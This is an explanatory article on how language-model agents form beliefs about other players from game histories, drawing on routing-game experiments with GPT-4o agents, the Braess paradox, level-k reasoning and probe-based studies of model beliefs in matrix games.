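# How language-model agents predict other agents from their past actions, and the errors they make

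## What must an agent work out when it can see what others did?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make its decisions. The program sends the model a text, called the prompt, and carries out the action given in the model's reply. Researchers now often have several such agents play a repeated game, in which the same agents face the same decision problem over many rounds and each agent's payoff depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Most of these games come from economics, where people have played them in laboratories for decades. They are simple enough that researchers can calculate what an agent should have done and measure how far its choice was from that.

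The model has no memory of its own from one round to the next. In the traffic game in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), every decision was a fresh call to the model, with a prompt that contained the rules and a written record of earlier rounds, which served as the agent's history. The agent has to work everything out again from that text each time, whereas a human player might remember a hunch from an earlier round.

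The agent must first read the history correctly, including which option it chose, how many others chose each option, and what it earned. It must then form a belief, which is the probabilities it assigns to the others' next actions or to the strategy they are following. Finally, it must choose a best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given what the others will do. Much of this may be visible in the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which reasoning models are trained to make long. Researchers can also try to decode a belief from the model's internal activity.

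An agent can fail at any one of these steps while doing the others well. It may misread a table and then reason correctly from the wrong number. It may also predict correctly but not take the action its prediction implies, a mismatch called a belief-action gap. The standard definition of Nash equilibrium also separates beliefs from actions. In *Learning and Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) define it as a situation in which every player best-responds to their beliefs about the others and those beliefs are correct.

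### Eighteen drivers and two roads

Goodyear and colleagues had eighteen copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play a traffic game. All eighteen drivers have the same start and destination, and each chooses the upper or lower road without knowing what the others are choosing. Each round, a driver receives 400 points and loses 210 for travel, plus 10 for every driver on the chosen road, including themselves. So a driver on a road with n drivers earns 190 − 10n points.

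This is a congestion game, in which an option gets worse as more agents choose it. In equilibrium the drivers split evenly, with nine on each road, and everybody earns 100. Anyone who switches becomes the tenth driver on the other road and earns 90.

Now suppose 13 drivers took the lower road and 5 took the upper. Each driver on the lower road earned 60. If only one of them had switched, the upper road would have had six drivers and that driver would have earned 130. Regret is the payoff the best available action would have earned minus the payoff received, so each lower-road driver's regret is 70. The five on the upper road earned 140 each and have no regret, since any of them would have earned only 50 as the fourteenth driver on the lower road.

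The figure of 70 comes from counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would happen, or would have happened, if someone acted differently. Here, one driver's choice changes while the other seventeen stay fixed. The answer is exact because the round is over. Anticipatory reasoning means forecasting what the others will do in the next round. Goodyear and colleagues combine the two in the phrase "counterfactual, anticipatory reasoning", which is understandable because a good decision needs both. But the distinction matters, because an agent can be good at one and bad at the other.

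Suppose each of the other 12 drivers on the lower road switches with probability s, and the 5 on the upper road stay there. An average of 5 + 12s of the driver's 17 rivals then take the upper road. The better road is the one that fewer than half of the rivals take, so the driver gains by switching only if 5 + 12s is below 8.5, which means s is below about 0.29.

| Chance that each of the other 12 switches | Others expected on the upper road | Expected payoff from staying | Expected payoff from switching |
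|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 60 | 130 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 90 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 120 | 70 |
| 1 | 17 | 180 | 10 |

The advantage of switching is 70 − 240s, where s is the probability that each of the other twelve drivers on the lower road switches. When s is zero, this equals the regret, 70, so last round's regret is a reliable guide to the next round if nobody else reacts to last round. But the other twelve drivers also have a regret of 70, and so the same reason to leave. Switching is better only if s is below about 0.29. If each of the lucky five leaves with probability 0.2, that threshold rises to 0.375.

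So the same history can justify opposite moves, and people do make both. In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) had groups of 18 people choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The most common pattern was the direct response, leaving a road after a bad payoff and staying after a good one. Some people did the reverse, the contrary response, which Selten and colleagues explain by suggesting that they expected a good payoff to attract a crowd. By the study's cut-offs, 44% of people were direct, 14% were contrary, and 42% did not clearly fit either label. These labels were inferred from when people switched roads, so what the contrary group believed is an interpretation.

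Meneguzzer (2019), in *Contrarians do better*, also found that direct responses were more common in a two-road experiment, but that contrary responders had shorter travel times on average. Given the threshold, a possible reason is that when enough people leave a slow road, it becomes the faster one. This can't work for everyone, because a population of contrarians would all stay on the crowded road, and leaving it would then be faster. Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, in *How individuals learn to take turns*, report that in earlier route-choice experiments, people who ignored the previous outcome did best on average.

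### Where the prediction comes from

Everything in the example depends on s, which does not appear in the history. An agent has to get it from a theory of how the others choose, and game theorists have three standard ones.

The simplest forecast is that the others will repeat their last move. Best-responding to that forecast is called Cournot adjustment, after the economist who applied it to competing firms in 1838. In the example, it means setting s to zero and switching roads. This works well if drivers revise their choices one at a time, because the split moves from 13-5 to 12-6, 11-7, 10-8 and then 9-9, where it stops. If they all revise at once, all thirteen switch together, and all eighteen drivers end up on the upper road, earning 10 each.

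Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, uses the whole history. Each agent assumes that the others draw their moves from fixed probabilities, estimates those probabilities from how often they made each move in the past, and best-responds to the estimate. The difference shows only after more than one round. In a sample record from the paper by Goodyear and colleagues, 13 drivers take the lower road and 5 the upper in round 1, 17 take the upper in round 2, and 14 take the lower in round 3. The agent reading this record took the more crowded road every time, so the numbers of *other* drivers on the lower road were 12, 1 and 13, an average of about 8.7 out of 17.

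Fictitious play therefore rates the roads as nearly equal, with an expected payoff of about 97 on the upper road and 93 on the lower. The repeat-the-last-move rule also favours the upper road, but by much more, 140 to 50. An agent that notices the crowd alternating between the roads expects the upper road to fill up next, so it takes the lower one. Three rounds are weak evidence for any pattern, but fictitious play would miss this one even after thirty, because it averages past moves and ignores their order.

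Fictitious play also assumes that the others choose with fixed probabilities, which is false whenever they are learning too. Helbing and colleagues point out that congestion games are potential games. In these games, the frequencies that fictitious play tracks are still known to approach a Nash equilibrium. Individual rounds may not resemble that equilibrium, because drivers who start with identical beliefs can all switch roads together while the long-run average approaches an even split.

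(An agent can also learn without predicting anyone. Lecture slides from Heidelberg University sort learning rules by the information they need, and reinforcement learning needs only one's own past choices and what they paid. Such an agent has no use for a record of what the others did.)

Level-k reasoning takes into account that the others are reasoning too. Level 0 follows some simple rule, level 1 best-responds to level 0, level 2 best-responds to level 1, and so on, with each level assuming that everyone else is exactly one level below. Suppose level-0 drivers in the traffic game repeat their last move. After the 13-5 split, a level-1 driver expects another 13-5 split and picks the upper road, whichever road they were on before. A level-2 driver expects all 17 others to take the upper road, so they pick the lower road and expect to earn 180. A level-3 driver expects everyone else to take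 the lower road and picks the upper.

The answer changes with each further step of reasoning and never settles. A driver who thinks one step further than the others does much better here, but one who thinks two steps further ends up back in the crowd with them. Thinking further ahead is no advantage by itself, so the driver needs to know how many steps the others take.

The level-k ladder has decent support as a description of people. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) reviews experiments in which level-k models often predict people's first responses to a game better than equilibrium does. In one such experiment, reported in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave people 16 different guessing games. They found that most people understood the games and tried to maximise their payoffs,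 but many had too simple a picture of the other player. These results are about first encounters, when players have no history to read. When there is a history, the modeller has to decide how level 0 responds to it, and "repeat the last move" is a natural choice but not the only one.

### Crowds to join and crowds to avoid

The drivers in the road example lost 10 points for every driver on the same road. In a coordination game, agents instead gain by matching or fitting in with each other's choices. For example, eighteen colleagues might choose between two messaging apps, each earning 10 points for everyone who picks the same app, including themselves. If they split 13-5, each member of the majority earns 130 points and each member of the minority earns 50. A member of the minority has a regret of 90, because joining the majority would have earned them 140.

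The critical number is still 8.5, but the inequality has turned round. In the coordination game an agent should pick whatever it expects *more* than 8.5 of the other 17 to pick, and in the congestion game whatever it expects fewer than 8.5 to pick. An agent could read the history perfectly, forecast perfectly, and still get every single round wrong by carrying the habit of one game into the other. (The vocabulary is slippery here. Selten and colleagues describe route choice as a coordination problem as well, because the drivers have to spread themselves out somehow. In the usual coordination games of the experimental literature, they note, everybody has to choose the same thing.)

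If all eighteen colleagues expect the first app to win, they all install it and the forecast comes true, but in a congestion game a shared forecast tends to make itself wrong. Moro's *The Minority Game* explains this with the El Farol bar problem, devised by the economist Brian Arthur. Every week, people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if it isn't too full, knowing only how many came in past weeks. If everyone believes that most will go, nobody goes. Moro adds that no forecast is the logically correct one, because many different models are reasonable given the same attendance figures, and nobody knows which model the others are using.

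All this makes it hard to spot an agent that is wrongly following the crowd. Herding means choosing an option because others chose it, instead of relying on one's own information or judgment. Installing the popular app isn't herding, because it gives the agent a higher payoff. A driver who stays on the crowded lower road might be herding, or might have worked out that the other twelve are about to leave. The action is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the driver believes. Other people's choices can also be worth copying because those people may know something, which is how information cascades begin. In the traffic game, however, every driver knows the payoffs, and the other drivers matter only because they take up space on the road.

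### When the others will react

So far we have treated the others' next move as something the driver can forecast but not influence. That is right within a single round, because everyone chooses at the same time. Over many rounds it is incomplete, because the driver's move today becomes part of the history the others see tomorrow. The others may barely notice one driver among eighteen, who changes the count by only one, but in a two-player game each player makes half the moves.

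The agent then has to respond to the other player's strategy, a complete rule that assigns a move to every possible history. The best response to a strategy can differ sharply from the best response to the next move it produces. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other loses 5. An agent that is certain, correctly, that its partner will cooperate next round does best in that round by defecting, which earns 5 instead of 3. But if the partner's strategy is to answer a defection with three rounds of defection, an agent that defects on the same correct forecast earns at most 5 over four rounds, while cooperating throughout would earn 12.

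Kang tested this with pairs of agents running Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. One version predicted the partner's next action and then chose its own. Another guessed the partner's whole strategy from a menu and simulated how its own possible plans would play out to compare them. Both had instructions to expect a particular cooperative strategy from the partner. In rounds 190 to 200, averaged over 20 runs, the predict-then-act agents were on the cooperative path 0% of the time and the planners 99.5%. In a separate test that also counted mutual defection as success, the predict-then-act agents scored 100%, so they weren't playing randomly. The menu and built-in simulation helped the planners a good deal, so their score is weak evidence of whether a model would plan this way unprompted.

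The same thing can happen when two drivers choose between a freeway and a side road, a game that Helbing and colleagues studied. If both take the freeway, each earns 0. If they separate, the one on the freeway earns 300 and the one on the side road loses 100. If both take the side road, each loses 200. A driver earns more on the freeway whatever the other does, so predicting the other's next move never gives a reason to take the side road. Yet two drivers who take turns average 100 per round instead of 0. Giving up the freeway in one round makes sense only for a driver who believes the other will do the same in a later one. Many pairs of people did end up taking turns, but it often took them a long time. In one example from the study, steady turn-taking began only after about 220 of the 300 rounds.

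## What happened when agents in a routing game were shown everyone's choices?

Goodyear and colleagues tested agents in the two-road traffic game and in a version with a third route. In both games, the conditions differed only in how the prompt described earlier rounds. Some agents saw how many drivers had taken each route, while others saw only their own choices and results. In the three-route game, the agents that saw everyone's choices ended up further from equilibrium. The results were more mixed in the two-route game.

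Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) had already run the experiment with people in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*. Groups of 18 chose routes for 40 rounds, with money at stake. Goodyear and colleagues replaced the people with their GPT-4o agents. They adapted the original instructions, including the cost of every stretch of road, and asked each agent to think step by step before choosing. They also set the model's randomness, called its temperature, to 1, so two agents with the same prompt could choose differently.

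### A shortcut that slows everyone down

Each road in the two-route game has two segments, one fixed and one congested. A driver always loses 210 points on the fixed segment and, on the congested segment, 10 points for every driver using it. The congested segment comes first on the upper road and second on the lower road. The three-route game adds a free bridge between the midpoints of the two roads, so a driver can take both congested segments and skip both fixed ones.

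Consider a driver on the upper road who is thinking about using the bridge. The first segment is the same either way. The second costs 210 on the upper road, but on the bridge route it costs at most 180, even if all eighteen drivers are on it. The bridge therefore saves at least 30 points whatever the others do, and the same is true for a driver on the lower road. (Goodyear and colleagues call the bridge a weakly dominant strategy, which would allow for ties. With these costs there are none.)

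But if everyone takes the bridge, all eighteen drivers use both congested segments, and each driver loses 180 on each segment, or 360 in total. Without the bridge, they would split nine and nine and lose 300 each, so the bridge lowers each driver's payoff from 100 to 40. This is the Braess paradox (1968), in which adding a road can make the journey worse for every driver even though each chooses sensibly.

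Rapoport and colleagues found that human players chose the bridge more often as they gained experience, although it sharply cut their earnings. On average, 14.82 of the 18 players took it. Gisches and Rapoport (2012), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, add that this shift was slow and that traffic kept varying from round to round.

A driver has to predict the others' choices in the game with two roads, but not in the game with the bridge, where the same route is best every time and the driver can work that out from the cost formulas in the prompt. Seeing a record of the others' choices therefore can't improve the driver's decision in the bridge game, but it can be a distraction.

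### Eight versions of the same history

Goodyear and colleagues varied the record in three ways. It showed either the number of drivers on every route or only the agent's own choice. It reported either the agent's payoff or its regret, which the program calculated for the agent. It was either a full transcript or a summary.

The full transcript was the whole conversation so far, including everything the agent had written in earlier rounds. The summary still listed the results of every round, in one message, but left out the agent's earlier replies, and with them its past reasoning.

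These three choices give eight formats, and all eighteen agents in a game had the same one. For the two-route game, the table below shows the standard deviation of the number of drivers on a road, which measures how much the traffic varied around its average. (The paper labels these figures standard errors, but they are far too large for that.) For the three-route game, the table shows the average number of drivers on the bridge.

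| History in the prompt | Two routes: swing in traffic | Three routes: drivers on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, payoffs, everyone's choices | 7.26 | 4.74 |
| Transcript, payoffs, own choices | 7.24 | 8.25 |
| Transcript, regret, everyone's choices | 6.71 | 9.90 |
| Transcript, regret, own choices | 7.99 | 17.52 |
| Summary, payoffs, everyone's choices | 3.52 | 10.88 |
| Summary, payoffs, own choices | 2.27 | 15.90 |
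| Summary, regret, everyone's choices | 2.94 | 17.36 |
| Summary, regret, own choices | 2.11 | 17.71 |
| *Drivers choosing at random* | *2.12* | *6* |
| *Equilibrium* | *0* | *18* |

### Why so few agents took the bridge

When agents saw a full transcript, payoffs and everyone's choices, an average of only 4.74 took the bridge, fewer than the six expected if they had picked routes at random. In a round with average traffic for that format, a driver on the upper road would have had a regret of about 84 points.

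Each of the three changes helped. Replacing the transcript with a summary raised the count from 4.74 to 10.88, replacing payoffs with regret raised it to 9.90, and hiding the others' choices raised it to 8.25. With all three changes, it was 17.71. The gains aren't additive, because the count can't exceed 18 and several formats were already close to that.

The agents that came to avoid the bridge probably chose it at first. In two trials where the history consisted of transcripts, regret and the agent's own choices, the distance from equilibrium was the same in all forty rounds, including the first, when there was no history to read. The average distance for that format was 17.52, so nearly all of the agents in those trials must have chosen the bridge in round 1. The format of the history can't affect round 1, so agents in the worst format presumably started with similar choices and left the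 bridge after reading about earlier rounds.

A record of payoffs could have that effect because it makes the bridge look worse as more drivers use it. A driver on the bridge earns 170 points when five drivers use it, 120 when ten do and 40 when all eighteen do. A record of regret, by contrast, shows zero for the bridge every time and at least 30 for either of the other routes. Goodyear and colleagues noticed in the agents' writing that those shown payoffs tended to express concern about congestion, while those shown regret settled on whichever route had produced little regret.

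One agent, which had a summary with payoffs and everyone's choices, wrote that the bridge might fill up if everyone thought the same way. It considered moving to a less popular route if more drivers joined. That would be good reasoning in the two-route game, but it is a mistake here. The upper and lower roads each share a congested segment with the bridge route, so leaving the bridge doesn't get a driver away from its traffic. The agent may have predicted the other drivers correctly, but the best route in this game doesn't depend on what they do.

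Cooperation is another possible explanation, but a poor one for the format with 4.74 drivers on the bridge. Everyone earns more if most drivers stay off the bridge, and *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate rather than play the Nash equilibrium when their prompts covered several rounds and described a game that wasn't zero-sum. But a cooperating group would split evenly between the upper and lower roads. In this format, each of those roads averaged between six and seven drivers with a standard deviation of almost seven, so most of the traffic was switching from one to the other. The prompt also told every agent to maximise its own payoff. The agents may have cooperated to some extent in the other formats.

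The agents shown payoffs and everyone's choices offer the fairest comparison with people, because Rapoport and colleagues told their players after each round which routes everyone had taken and what those routes had cost. With that information, 14.82 people took the bridge on average, compared with 4.74 agents given a transcript and 10.88 given a summary.

Goodyear and colleagues also ran two standard learning algorithms in the same games. Multiplicative weights makes a driver more likely to choose a route according to the payoff it would have given in each past round, whether or not the driver took it. EXP3 learns only from the payoffs of the routes the driver took. The algorithms averaged 13.87 and 13.81 drivers on the bridge, respectively, and the agents with the best format did better, averaging 17.71.

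It wouldn't be right to read much into this victory, since the agents had the cost formulas and the algorithms did not.

 

The algorithms also start from an even three-way split and move away from it at a fixed rate, so their averages include a long run-up. A higher rate would have brought multiplicative weights closer to 18, because the same route is best in every round. (The EXP3 figure is puzzling as well. In the textbook version of the algorithm, the paper's exploration setting of 0.75 means picking a route at random three-quarters of the time, which would cap the average at nine drivers on the bridge.)

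### Two roads and a swinging crowd

In the two-route game, equilibrium is nine agents on each road. Agents shown full transcripts, payoffs and everyone's choices came very close on average, with 9.03 on the upper road and 8.97 on the lower. People averaged 9.02 and 8.98.

But an average of nine can come from 16 drivers in one round and two in the next, which is roughly what happened. Goodyear and colleagues counted the drivers on whichever road was emptier in each round. That road held about 15% of the agents, or fewer than three, when they saw full transcripts and about 40% when they saw summaries, compared with 50% in equilibrium.

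If each of eighteen drivers chose a road by tossing a fair coin every round, the emptier road would hold about 41% of the drivers on average. The agents with summaries spread out about as evenly as that, while the agents with transcripts spread out much less evenly. In a round with 15 drivers on one road and three on the other, each of the 15 has a regret of 110, which averages 92 across all the drivers. Drivers tossing coins would average about 17. Goodyear and colleagues report that summaries cut regret by a factor of four to five.

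Tossing a coin is an equilibrium strategy in this game, so doing only as well as a coin toss isn't a poor result, but it doesn't require reading any history.

The agents with summaries, however, switched roads less often than the agents with transcripts, and their traffic moved closer to an even split as the rounds went on, so they weren't just choosing at random. The transcript agents showed little or no such trend. Agents shown summaries, regret and their own choices earned about as much as the two learning algorithms while switching far less. That format also had the least even average split, 7.86 to 10.14, perhaps because some groups stopped switching slightly too early. Stopping early does little harm, because with eight drivers on one road and ten on the other, a driver on the fuller road has a regret of only 10 points.

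When agents were given summaries, seeing everyone's choices seems to have made the swings larger. With payoffs, the swings were 3.52 for agents that saw everyone's choices and 2.27 for agents that saw only their own. With regret, they were 2.94 and 2.11. When agents were given transcripts, seeing everyone's choices made no difference if the record gave payoffs, and if it gave regret, the swings were larger for agents that saw only their own choices. Goodyear and colleagues find that agents shown only their own choices switched less in both games, but the crowd clearly still swung when the others' choices were hidden.

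One reason may be that agents could still work out the others' choices from their own payoffs. A driver who earned 60 points must have shared the road with twelve others, which leaves five on the other road. Gisches and Rapoport say the same of the human experiments, where the networks were simple enough for players to deduce what everyone did from their own results. An agent that saw only its own choices and payoffs therefore had all the information that an agent shown everyone's choices had. When the two behaved differently, the cause must have been that one was given the number of drivers on each road and the other had to work it out.

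Gisches and Rapoport tested how the information affects people, using a larger network in which players couldn't make that deduction. They put 180 students into ten groups of 18. In half of the groups, players learned everyone's choices after each round, and in the other half they learned only about the route they had taken. Both sets of groups chose routes in nearly the same proportions. The fully informed groups earned about 10% less in a network with shortcuts and under 3% less in one without. The Braess paradox explains part of the 10% gap, because the fully informed groups found the equilibrium sooner.

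In the experiment by Selten and colleagues, the standard deviation of the traffic fell slightly, from 1.78 to 1.67, when people learned the travel time on both roads instead of just their own. So information about others can help or hurt people, but only slightly. That game had different costs from the agents' game, but it also had eighteen drivers and two roads. None of its twelve groups had a standard deviation above 1.94, compared with around seven for the agents with transcripts.

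### Leaving with the crowd

Goodyear and colleagues read the agents' reasoning to find out what was going wrong. In the most interesting error they describe, an agent sees that one road was crowded and makes a good prediction that many of its drivers will leave, but then leaves with them.

Suppose 15 drivers took the lower road and three took the upper. A driver on the lower road correctly predicts that 12 of the other 14 will move to the upper road. By staying, the driver would share the lower road with two others and earn 160 points. Acting against the prediction and moving too makes the driver the sixteenth on the upper road, where the payoff is 30 points, 130 fewer than for staying.

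Two of the agents' reasoning traces show this pattern in the two-route game. In one, the upper road had been congested, and the agent expected many drivers to switch to the lower road, but then switched there itself. In the other, the lower road had given low payoffs, so the agent expected some drivers to move to the upper road and decided to follow them.

This would make the crowd swing between roads, but so would agents that never think about the others and simply choose whichever road was emptier last time. Goodyear and colleagues also offer that explanation, noting that agents with transcripts often looked only at the previous round. Both kinds of agent make the same move, so we can distinguish them only by their written reasoning, not by traffic counts.

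The paper's table of reasoning traces covers only one agent, in the last round of one trial, for each format and game. That is 16 decisions, whereas one full trial of each would contain 11,520. Goodyear and colleagues call these "only anecdotal observations", and their table describes the agents' reasoning instead of quoting it. The traces show that the error exists, but not how common it is or how much of the swinging it explains.

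The second trace may not show an error. After a 15-3 split, leaving the 15-driver route is still the better choice if each of the other 14 drivers on it has less than about a 39% chance of leaving. An agent that expects "some" of them to switch could reasonably switch too. The first agent expected "many" to switch, so its decision is harder to defend.

The paper also suggests that seeing everyone's actions leads agents into this error, and that showing them only their own seems to reduce it. This is hard to check because the paper's labels for the formats conflict. In its definitions, O in a format's code means own actions only and E means everyone's, and the sample prompts match this. But a table of the formats describes the O versions as including others' actions. The definitions are more likely to be right, since they also match the paper's conclusions, so the results above follow them.

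On that reading, the first and clearer error came from an agent that had never been shown the others' choices, so it must have inferred the congestion from its own payoff. The explanation would still fail if the letters were swapped, because one error is labeled O and the other E, so one of them would still come from an agent shown only its own choices.

Both errors occurred with the full transcript. In all four transcript traces from the two-route game, the agent expected traffic to shift between the roads. In the four summary traces, the agent mostly relied on which road had produced high payoffs or little regret. Perhaps an agent that has once written about where the others will go returns to that idea when it rereads its own replies. Nobody has tested this, and four traces of each kind are very few, but it fits the numbers better than the idea that seeing others' choices causes the errors.

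The paper's best format, which showed agents their regret, still gave them information about others' choices. In the two-route game, a regret of 70 means there were 13 drivers on the agent's road, and a regret of zero means there were nine or fewer. The program had already used everyone's choices to calculate how the agent would have done on the other road. So the result is better evidence that agents benefit from having this calculation done for them than that they benefit from knowing less about each other.

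Other agents have erred in the opposite direction. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents avoided the emptier road, while people given the same warning took it. The agents' choice is consistent with predicting a rush to the emptier road and acting on that prediction, but other motives could also explain it.

### Forty commuters who settled down

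Agents in a very similar game have found the equilibrium and stayed there. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (Liu, Yang and Yin, 2025), 40 agents commuted for 20 simulated days by one of two routes. The first route takes 20 minutes plus 3 minutes for every driver on it, and the second takes 40 minutes plus 1 minute for every driver on it. In equilibrium, 15 drivers take the first route and 25 take the second, and everyone travels for 65 minutes.

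On day 1 all forty agents chose the first route, which looks faster on paper, and spent 140 minutes on it. Some then switched and others stayed. If all of them had switched, they would have spent 80 minutes on the second route while the first stood empty, and might have gone back and forth like the agents with transcripts. After six days of adjustment, 15 agents were on the first route and 25 on the second, and the split remained stable.

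The agents in this study knew only their own travel times, but something besides hiding the others' choices must have helped them. Goodyear and colleagues' agents swung wildly even when their records showed only their own choices, as long as they had full transcripts.

The most likely explanation is inertia. Liu and colleagues prompted their agents to be reluctant to change their habits, as human commuters are. If only a few drivers leave a slow road each day, they can reach the equilibrium even if they consider only the previous day. The prompt also reminded the agents that others were adjusting at the same time, a reminder that Goodyear and colleagues' agents didn't get. The smaller differences were that Liu and colleagues' agents relied mainly on recent days instead of the whole history, checked a decision by imagining its outcome before committing to it, and chose between two routes that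 weren't identical.

Liu and colleagues removed two of these prompts, but only in a separate simulation in which 40 agents chose when to leave for work. Without the reminder about others, the agents left earlier, met congestion anyway, and left earlier still. Without the inertia prompt, they overreacted to delays, and their departure times settled more slowly or not at all. It seems reasonable to expect the same in route choice, where overreaction makes the crowd swing between routes, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

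*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025) offers some support from a different design. One DeepSeek-V3.1 agent stood for all the travellers with the same start and destination, and each day it saw the travel times on every route. When the agent itself set the share of travellers taking each route, traffic was usually still oscillating after 50 days, though on the largest of the three road networks one version did settle. When it only named the routes that should get more travellers, and a fixed rule moved the shares by smaller and smaller steps, traffic came close to equilibrium after about ten days. Sun and Li attribute the oscillation to the model not slowing its adjustments over time. Moving too many drivers at once is therefore enough to keep traffic oscillating, even without a crowd of separate agents misjudging each other.

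A slight preference for familiar routes may not be enough to stop agents from switching back and forth. The travellers in *AI-Driven Day-to-Day Route Choice* (2024), some of which ran on GPT-4o, favoured routes they had used before and switched in mostly human-like ways. Sun and Li nevertheless describe that kind of simulation as unstable, with travellers still changing between two identical routes long after the start.

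Agents may also switch back and forth between routes less when they have another way to avoid traffic. In *AgenticMobility* (2026), a 100-day simulation, travellers could change their departure time as well as their route. From one day to the next, they changed their departure time 29% of the time and their route only 3% of the time, or 4% among those with more than one route available. In the two-road game, all the drivers left at the same time, so they could respond to a crowded road only by moving to the other one, along with everyone else who switched.

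## How do agents misread the history of others' actions?

In the routing games, every driver was reacting to the others, so it was hard to say what any one driver should have believed from the history. Misreading is easier to measure when the opponent never adapts. If the opponent plays A with the same hidden probability in every round, researchers can estimate that probability from the history and compare the agent's belief with the estimate.

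*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In each round of the game, two players choose A or B at the same time, and a two-by-two table gives their payoffs for each combination. The model gets the table and the full history in its prompt and must reply with a single letter, so it cannot write out any reasoning.

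A program chose the opponent's strategy at random and generated a record of up to 30 rounds of play, including the moves attributed to the model. The model's own earlier decisions therefore had no effect on the record it read.

### Two ways to find out what a model believes

As a language model processes a prompt, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called hidden states. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights that best predict the opponent's true strategy in one set of games, then test the formula on new games. Sobotka and colleagues applied their probes to the hidden states at the end of the prompt, just before the model chose its letter. They also asked the model about the opponent by adding a question to the description of the game.

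The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five comparisons, including some from a card game and a word game about finding an impostor. The exception was the comparison involving the secret word in the word game, where an ordinary probe wasn't practical and the researchers used a cruder method.

The comparison slightly favored the probe, because it had been trained on thousands of games with known answers, while the model had no such practice at stating its beliefs. Suppose the opponent has played A in both of the first two rounds. A model that reports the raw frequency will put the probability of A at 100%. But in these games every probability was equally likely at the start, so the best estimate is 75%. A probe can learn to make this adjustment from its training games, which could explain some of the gap.

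A probe might also do the inference itself, using moves that the hidden states only store. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw record of moves. It estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe trained on hidden states, but that task takes little more than counting the A's. Two other tasks were harder: finding the game's equilibrium and telling which of two types of opponent the model faced. On these, the probe trained on the raw record did no better than chance, while the one trained on hidden states did much better than chance. The model must therefore have done some of the inference for those two tasks.

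None of this shows that the model uses the information when it chooses a move. Some philosophers would also object to the word "belief". *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that it is unclear what a degree of belief would be for a language model. Sobotka and colleagues avoid the question by defining an internal belief as the estimate a linear probe can recover.

### One inference step, then two

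To make the task harder, the researchers described two types of opponent in the prompt and had the model work out which one it was facing. In a sample prompt, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. The model can identify the type in one inference step, by estimating how often the opponent plays A and picking the closer type. Probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

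That is better than it sounds, because the opponent's moves are random. With these two types and eight rounds of history, even the best strategy, always choosing the likelier type, would be right only about 85% of the time.

In the two-step version, each round had a colour, blue or red, and each type had a separate strategy for each colour. The model had to estimate both strategies before it could match the pair to a type, and accuracy fell below 65%.

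The second colour can make the problem easier for a careful reader. In the sample prompt, the first type plays A in 82% of red rounds and the second in only 5%, so seeing one A in a red round multiplies the odds of the first type by about 16. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, did better with two steps than with one. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the second pair of strategies gave them another chance to tell the types apart. The open models had the same evidence but seem to have been unable to combine it without writing out their reasoning.

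Another version gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out each type's equilibrium strategy and compare it with the record. Accuracy stayed low or fell further, in some cases almost to chance. A more flexible, non-linear probe and the models' stated answers showed the same decline as the number of steps increased. It is therefore unlikely that the models had worked out the type but stored it in a form that a linear probe couldn't read.

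### The first round and the latest

When an opponent's strategy never changes, its early, middle and late moves are equally informative. Yet in round 15 of Llama's games, a probe decoded the opponent's first and latest moves most easily. It recovered them almost perfectly after only about 20 passes through its training data, and it needed the most training for moves in the middle.

Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this by behaving well at the start and the end and cheating in between. The decoding result does not establish that this tactic would work, because it measures how easily a probe can find a move, not how much weight the model gives it.

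*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) provides more direct evidence of a bias towards the latest round. In its experiments, models chose repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs. They responded strongly to a rare outcome on the next trial. In tasks without rare outcomes, their success was highly correlated with the results of the previous trial but not with earlier results. The drivers with full transcripts in the routing game were similarly short-sighted.

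Concentrating on recent rounds can be reasonable. The basic prompt in the matrix games included a warning that players "may adapt their strategies", which is a good reason to discount old rounds, even though this opponent never adapted. Favouring round 1 over round 5 is harder to justify.

### How far should one move shift a belief?

An agent can also read a new move correctly but change its belief by the wrong amount. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of this called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient.

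The measure uses log odds. The odds of type 1 are its probability divided by the probability of type 2, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, a new move should change the log odds by:

log (probability of the move under type 1 ÷ probability of the move under type 2)

For example, an agent might start out giving 50% each to type 1, which plays A with probability 0.28, and type 2, which plays A with probability 0.63. The odds of type 1 are then 1, so the log odds are 0. If the opponent plays A, the log odds should change by log(0.28 ÷ 0.63), or −0.81, which lowers the odds of type 1 to 0.44 and its probability to 31%. An agent that lowers the probability only to 40% has changed its log odds by log(0.40 ÷ 0.60), or −0.41, half the correct change.

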